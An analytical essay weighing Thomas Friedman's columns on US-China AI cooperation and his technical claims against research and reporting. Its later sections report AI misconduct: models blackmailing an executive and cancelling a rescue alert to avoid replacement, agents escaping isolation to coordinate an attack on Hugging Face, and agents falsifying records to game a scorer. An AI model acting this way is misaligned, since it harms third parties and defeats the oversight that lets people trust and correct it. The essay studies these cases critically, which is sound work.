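More modestly, the two countries could talk about AI risks without trusting each other or ending the race. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that they "aren't ready to slow down" but still have plenty to talk about. Singer had likewise recommended talks limited to the most extreme risks. The two governments could warn each other of serious accidents, ask questions during a suspicious attack and learn roughly what the other is testing, without giving up any capability. The comparison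 in Yang (2026), *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, fits this approach because governments bargain over how many missiles each may keep, but even hostile ones benefit from hearing early about an outbreak.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 is a good precedent. It came nine years before their first agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons. Friedman could cite the same history, because the larger agreements eventually followed. But while a hotline can keep two governments from going to war over an attack they have misread, it can't stop the attackers he fears. An AI company may also be the first to know that something has gone wrong, in which case officials can't warn anyone until the company tells them.

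### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi held a two-day summit in Beijing in mid-May, as the Miami Herald's *Is America in Decline and China Rising?* (2026) records. Friedman had wanted them to agree there to work together on AI, because "Later will be too late." But in September Trump's team announced an AI dialogue and a hotline as new steps, so the Beijing summit had evidently set up neither. That outcome counts against Friedman's 2025 forecast that the two countries would "have no choice" but to cooperate. People who thought no deal was possible would have predicted it, and those who wanted only emergency contacts did not yet have any to cite.

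By September, other writers were taking similar positions to Friedman's. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) urged the United States and China to make safety a shared priority. Hyams once ran the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political action committee that supports AI guardrails. In *President Trump's Date With Destiny?*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) thought Trump might change course if AI stocks and his poll numbers kept falling. He noted that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, was joining Senator Bernie Sanders to campaign for human control of AI.

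The Oman Observer ran *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (Friedman, 2026) the day before the state dinner for Xi in Washington. Friedman opened it with Trump's 2020 prediction that the coronavirus would go away by April. Argentina's La Nación published the column as *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* ("Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry") (Friedman, 2026). According to La Nación's summary, Trump and Xi must cooperate before a crisis forces them to act too late.

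A week later Uruguay's El País ran what is probably the same column under the title *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA* (Friedman, 2026). The standfirst contains a sharper charge, that the big American and Chinese AI companies are not being honest about how little they understand the power and reach of their models.

The charge is only partly fair. In 2023 Google's head of research told Friedman that the engineering was ahead of the science. Prescott reports that within days of the September column, OpenAI announced it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped a secure test environment and took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic disclosed that its newest model showed "misaligned behavior" at least 1.5% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic made these problems public, though they may still overstate how much they can explain. Both companies are American,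 so their disclosures are not evidence of how candid the Chinese companies are.

These incidents also differ from the danger Friedman feared in his April and May columns, which was people misusing AI. OpenAI's model misbehaved without anyone telling it to. He had allowed for this in 2025, when he called AI a quadruple-use technology. Limits on who can obtain a model would not have helped, because this one escaped from the company that built it.

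The summit produced little. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, reports that the two leaders extended their trade truce by two months, announced an "incident line" for AI emergencies and promised to meet again in China within that period. She concludes that neither government intends to slow down. Prescott is unsure that the line amounts to much, since it might mean only that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls. He also cites a WIRED report that Trump had not approved a more formal system and that China had not committed to one.

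The line, so far as it exists, supports Gewirtz and Sheehan's argument, because it is a channel for emergencies and does not limit either country's AI. If WIRED was right, the two governments had not yet settled even the line. Neither Prescott nor García Herrero connects it with Friedman's columns, and a telephone link falls far short of the system that Friedman and Mundie designed.

Trump's statements support those who thought no deal was possible. At the United Nations on September 22, he compared worries about AI safety to "hoaxes" such as climate change and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. After meeting Xi, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But these statements don't support the usual reason for expecting no deal, that Beijing would cheat, because Trump turned down an agreement before there was one for Beijing to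 break. It also remains uncertain what China would have accepted, since the account of its position comes from Trump.

Trump brought the heads of AI and technology companies together with Xi, which was part of what Friedman had asked for in May, but the occasion was a state dinner with no negotiations.

Friedman's next column, on September 29, was much angrier. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 'unrestrained ignorance' is leaving Americans exposed to new 'viruses'* (2026), he accused Trump of exposing the country to "digital, biological and diplomatic" viruses. The biological virus referred to cuts to the public health agency, and the diplomatic one to the stalled peace plan for Gaza. He wrote that Trump, his party and the technology executives who had "effectively paid them" to leave the industry alone "had better pray" that no destructive AI event happened before the midterm elections.

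In 2025 Friedman had described mistrust between the two countries as the main obstacle. He now blamed Trump's indifference and the industry's money. This explanation fits the September summit better, but these obstacles are also harder for his plan to overcome, because a system for verifying promises doesn't help if the president doesn't want to make any.

Two sources refer to larger agreements, but neither establishes that the governments made one. Pentland mentioned a recent US-China agreement on trustworthy AI agents, but neither Prescott nor García Herrero includes it in their accounts of the summit. In November the newsletter Tangle filed *We're getting a lot wrong about AI* (Wood, 2026) under several topics, including a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The label does not show whether China is a party to the accord.

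On November 18 El País published another of Friedman's columns, *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* ("The great change coming in US-China relations") (Friedman, 2026). The standfirst says that in 2027 both countries will fully grasp the scale of AI, as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat. In May he had written that there was "no more road" to kick the can down. The new date makes his forecast easier to check than most of his earlier ones, but the two governments could fully grasp the threat and still decide to race. A better test for 2027 is whether they agree on any limit on who can obtain the most dangerous models.

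## Is his account of the technology sound?

Friedman's appeals to Trump and Xi depend on claims about what AI systems already do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made the most direct objection to those claims in "Magical Thinking on AI", a reply to his recent columns that she published in her newsletter *AI* on September 15, 2025. According to The Decoder, she argued that Friedman credits AI with mysterious powers that really come from human data and fairly simple mechanisms. Her examples included AI that "teaches itself" languages and chatbots that pursue hidden agendas. She wrote that training data could explain such cases, and she regarded them as debunked.

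She was largely right about the languages. Her argument about the hidden agendas was the stronger one in 2025, but an incident in July 2026 weakened it.

### How models learned to translate

The language example comes from Craig Mundie. In the September 2025 column, he told Friedman that companies had trained their early models on internet text, mostly English with some other languages, and "then one day" realized that the models could translate. Nobody had programmed them to. Mundie compared this to a child growing up with multilingual parents. Friedman called it "the phase change", from explicitly programmed computers to systems that could learn, create and "improve autonomously".

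But Google had already offered translation without hand-written rules since the 2000s. Its engineers collected millions of sentences paired with human translations, and the software learned from those pairs. Large language models surprised researchers by translating when nobody had deliberately given them such pairs, although some might have got into the training text by accident.

Google trained its model PaLM on text that included many translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined that text, which contained 780 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). It found more than 30 million pairs of sentences, one in English and one in any of 44 other languages, that appeared in the same passage and translated each other. Only 0.34% of passages contained such a pair, but PaLM still received thousands of examples for every language and more than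 a million for each of the most common.

The accidental pairs were also nearly as good for training as deliberate ones. The researchers trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1.

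Briakou and her colleagues tested how much the pairs mattered by training small versions of PaLM with and without them. These had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the full model has 540 billion. Text containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training data. Without it, the smaller model's score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while the larger model's fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model still scored 17.3 when the researchers removed nearly all the text that wasn't English, but it could do this only with languages in the Latin alphabet. They suspect that their filters missed some foreign text and that similar spelling helped. Nobody repeated the test on the full PaLM, so it isn't clear how much a model of that size needed the pairs.

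So Mitchell is right that the training data explains much of the ability. Mundie's comparison also mostly holds up, since a child in a bilingual home hears the same thing in two languages too. Friedman's conclusion that the machine was improving autonomously is weak, because PaLM learned from text that engineers had collected, in a training run they had designed.

This doesn't imply a low ceiling on what AI can do. Mitchell's 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, describes tests in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of Oliver's kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. But they published those results in 2025, and AI has since produced a proof about matrix multiplication that no training text contained. Its abilities may still be uneven, because success in research mathematics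 doesn't guarantee success on simple word problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. If Mitchell is right, it is too early for Friedman to be as confident as he is, or for anyone to be confident that the mechanisms are too simple to matter.

### Blackmail and a cancelled rescue

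Friedman's evidence that models are "scheming against us" is an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 as "Agentic Misalignment". He took it from a Bloomberg article. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and watched what they did when their instructions conflicted with those companies' plans.

In the best-known scenario, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*, Claude controlled an email account and was instructed to "promote American industrial competitiveness". The emails showed that the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace the model, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Other models' rates varied widely.

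Friedman chose a more extreme scenario, in which the executive lay unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. A rescue alert had gone out, and more than half of the models canceled it, although their instructions allowed them to cancel only false alarms.

Anthropic had ruled out the milder choices. As *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* explains, the models learned that the company's decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that the rescue scenario was even more contrived than the others. It also said it had not seen such behavior in real use.

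Friedman mentioned none of these caveats, and he drew conclusions the experiment doesn't support. He wrote that models are "getting better" at scheming, but a single round of tests can't show a trend. He also wrote of "hidden goals", but Anthropic had supplied the goal in the blackmail scenario, and in the rescue scenario the models "detailed their reasoning", according to the Bloomberg passage he quoted.

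Alarming stories about AI often lose such details in the retelling. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) revisits the story that GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model did invent the excuse that it was visually impaired, but the plan came from researchers, who told it to use TaskRabbit, gave it an account and a false human identity, and prompted it when it lost track of the job.

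Anthropic later gave an explanation close to Mitchell's, attributing the blackmail to the way science fiction portrays AI, according to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*. That makes the behavior less mysterious, but an agent that cancels a rescue because its training included novels about murderous computers does as much damage as one that cancels it for any other reason.

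### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company, and nobody had scripted the attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were doing this.

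METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, and the safety group Redwood Research reconstructed the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken by the intended route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to compute the proof without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their records and fail them, so they set about faking the records. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

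They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have handed in the computed answers and passed.

Mitchell's side's best reply to the 2025 experiment was that it was staged, but that charge mostly fails here. The agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw. An impossible task creates pressure to cheat, but nobody steered them toward another company's servers, and an agent could have reported that its task was impossible. METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. At least one declined and described the activity as malicious, according to the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls assuming that earlier reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled account of something routine. The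 investigator had expected too little of these systems, so Friedman was not the only one whose picture of them needed correcting.

Training may still explain what happened. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they were ready to take orders from each other. METR did not examine how the behavior arose.

Friedman can cite the incident as an example of what he calls quadruple use, since the agents did harm that no person had asked for. It only partly supports "scheming against us". Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the scorer. Their goal of a passing grade came from the test, and nothing in the findings suggests the secret aim at odds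 with human survival that Friedman had warned of.

It's also uncertain how far the incident applies to the AI most people use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on what OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype, not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, though OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

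### A new species?

Mundie used the phrase "a new species" for the superintelligent machine he expects soon. By the end of the 2025 column, Friedman applied the phrase to existing AI, over which people "still retain some edge and control".

The message board is the best evidence for his account. The agents expressed excitement at finding one another and developed rules for sharing equipment. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest, which resembles the behavior of an ant colony. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described this as sacrificing their own.

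But a species reproduces and keeps itself alive. OpenAI launched all of these agents, including the newcomer, and set their budgets. A large share of them stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. The sacrifices also fit badly with the 2025 experiment, in which models wrote that they were trying to avoid replacement. Agents that deliberately end their own runs to help others cheat on a test don't show a general drive to survive.

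Calling the agents a species also does some harm, because it draws attention away from the decisions of the company that made them. Days before the attack, OpenAI had investigated how earlier agents gained control of the internal software that these agents later used to communicate. It wiped the old messages, made changes and restarted the tests.

### Can AI supervise AI?

The investigation also bears on Mundie's principle that only AI can regulate AI. Mitchell, by contrast, wants people to lead regulation. METR's three-person team had six days at OpenAI's offices to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The team could not have read them all, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Mundie is right that people read too slowly for this task.

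The AI analysts were poor judges, however. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved. METR noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

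This counts against Mundie's trust adjudicator. Once the agents believed that an automatic judge would inspect their records, hundreds of them worked for days to deceive it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contained falsified output. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents had not found a general way past the scorer by July 13. An adjudicator might therefore work for a while, but it would have to resist such efforts in every device, for years, from agents that knew it was really there.

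METR's own arrangement is closer to what Mitchell asks for. People chose the questions, let AI do the reading, and checked what they could. The arrangement also depended on OpenAI's consent, since the company set the scope and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR considered it a strong precedent, but a commenter on LessWrong thought the terms far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access American crash investigators have.

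### Relying on one adviser

Mitchell also objected that much of Friedman's argument relies on Mundie. The blog flyingpenguin made the same objection, much more harshly, in April 2026 after the column on Claude Mythos. It argued that a columnist who calls someone his technology "tutor" can't tell whether the tutor is wrong. The column quoted Mundie at length and, according to the blog, cited no other technical source.

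Friedman is open about his dependence on Mundie. In September 2025 he told readers that he had "relied heavily on Mundie's thinking" and considered him a partner in forming the thesis. Many columnists are less candid about their sources, though Friedman had earlier left out some of Mundie's business roles. But the disclosure is no substitute for a second opinion on Mundie's design. Friedman quotes other experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compares AI to a tiger cub that may grow up dangerous. Hinton's remark supports the general worry but has no bearing on the design.

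Friedman's dependence on Mundie matters most where readers can't check what Mundie says. They can look up how PaLM learned to translate, but only Mundie vouches for the experiment with fables. Friedman also says the Chinese are often more worried about AI than American industry or government are, based on what Mundie "often senses" in private meetings.

The blog also lists Mundie's own failures. Alliant, the computer company he co-founded in 1982, went bankrupt ten years later. At Microsoft he championed Windows CE, the Pocket PC, interactive television and WebTV, which the company bought for $425 million. Microsoft no longer sells any of them. The company also fell behind in search, phones and social networks while he was helping to set its strategy, though the blog concedes that Microsoft's chief executive overruled some recommendations and that other divisions may have been to blame.

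None of this settles whether a claim about AI is true. METR's findings don't depend on whether WebTV succeeded. An adviser's record is some evidence about his forecasts, but Mundie's is less damning than the blog supposes. People now carry pocket computers and watch television over the internet. Mundie backed the right ideas too early or in the wrong form, and other companies made them work. That is a reason to doubt his dates for AGI more than his view of where the technology is heading.

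On computer security, the blog is partly right. It says Friedman wrote about automated flaw-finding as though nobody had heard of fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs until it breaks), static analysis (checking code without running it) or red teams (experts who attack a system to test it). It also calls his scenario of children accidentally taking down a power grid stale, since Americans had the same fear about teenagers with modems in 1983.

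Old methods still matter. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face shut them out by cutting off their access. But AI also adds abilities that older tools such as fuzzers lack. Hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the attack around the clock, and they went from a first successful trick to deep access in about a day.

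Cooperating with China is compatible with restricting its access to chips, though the blog's last charge is that Friedman overlooked a contradiction between the two. The combination fits the co-opetition he had called for in 2025, and during the Cold War the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on missiles. But the chip controls do make his plan harder to negotiate. Beijing could make looser controls a condition of joining, and Friedman hasn't said whether he would accept that.
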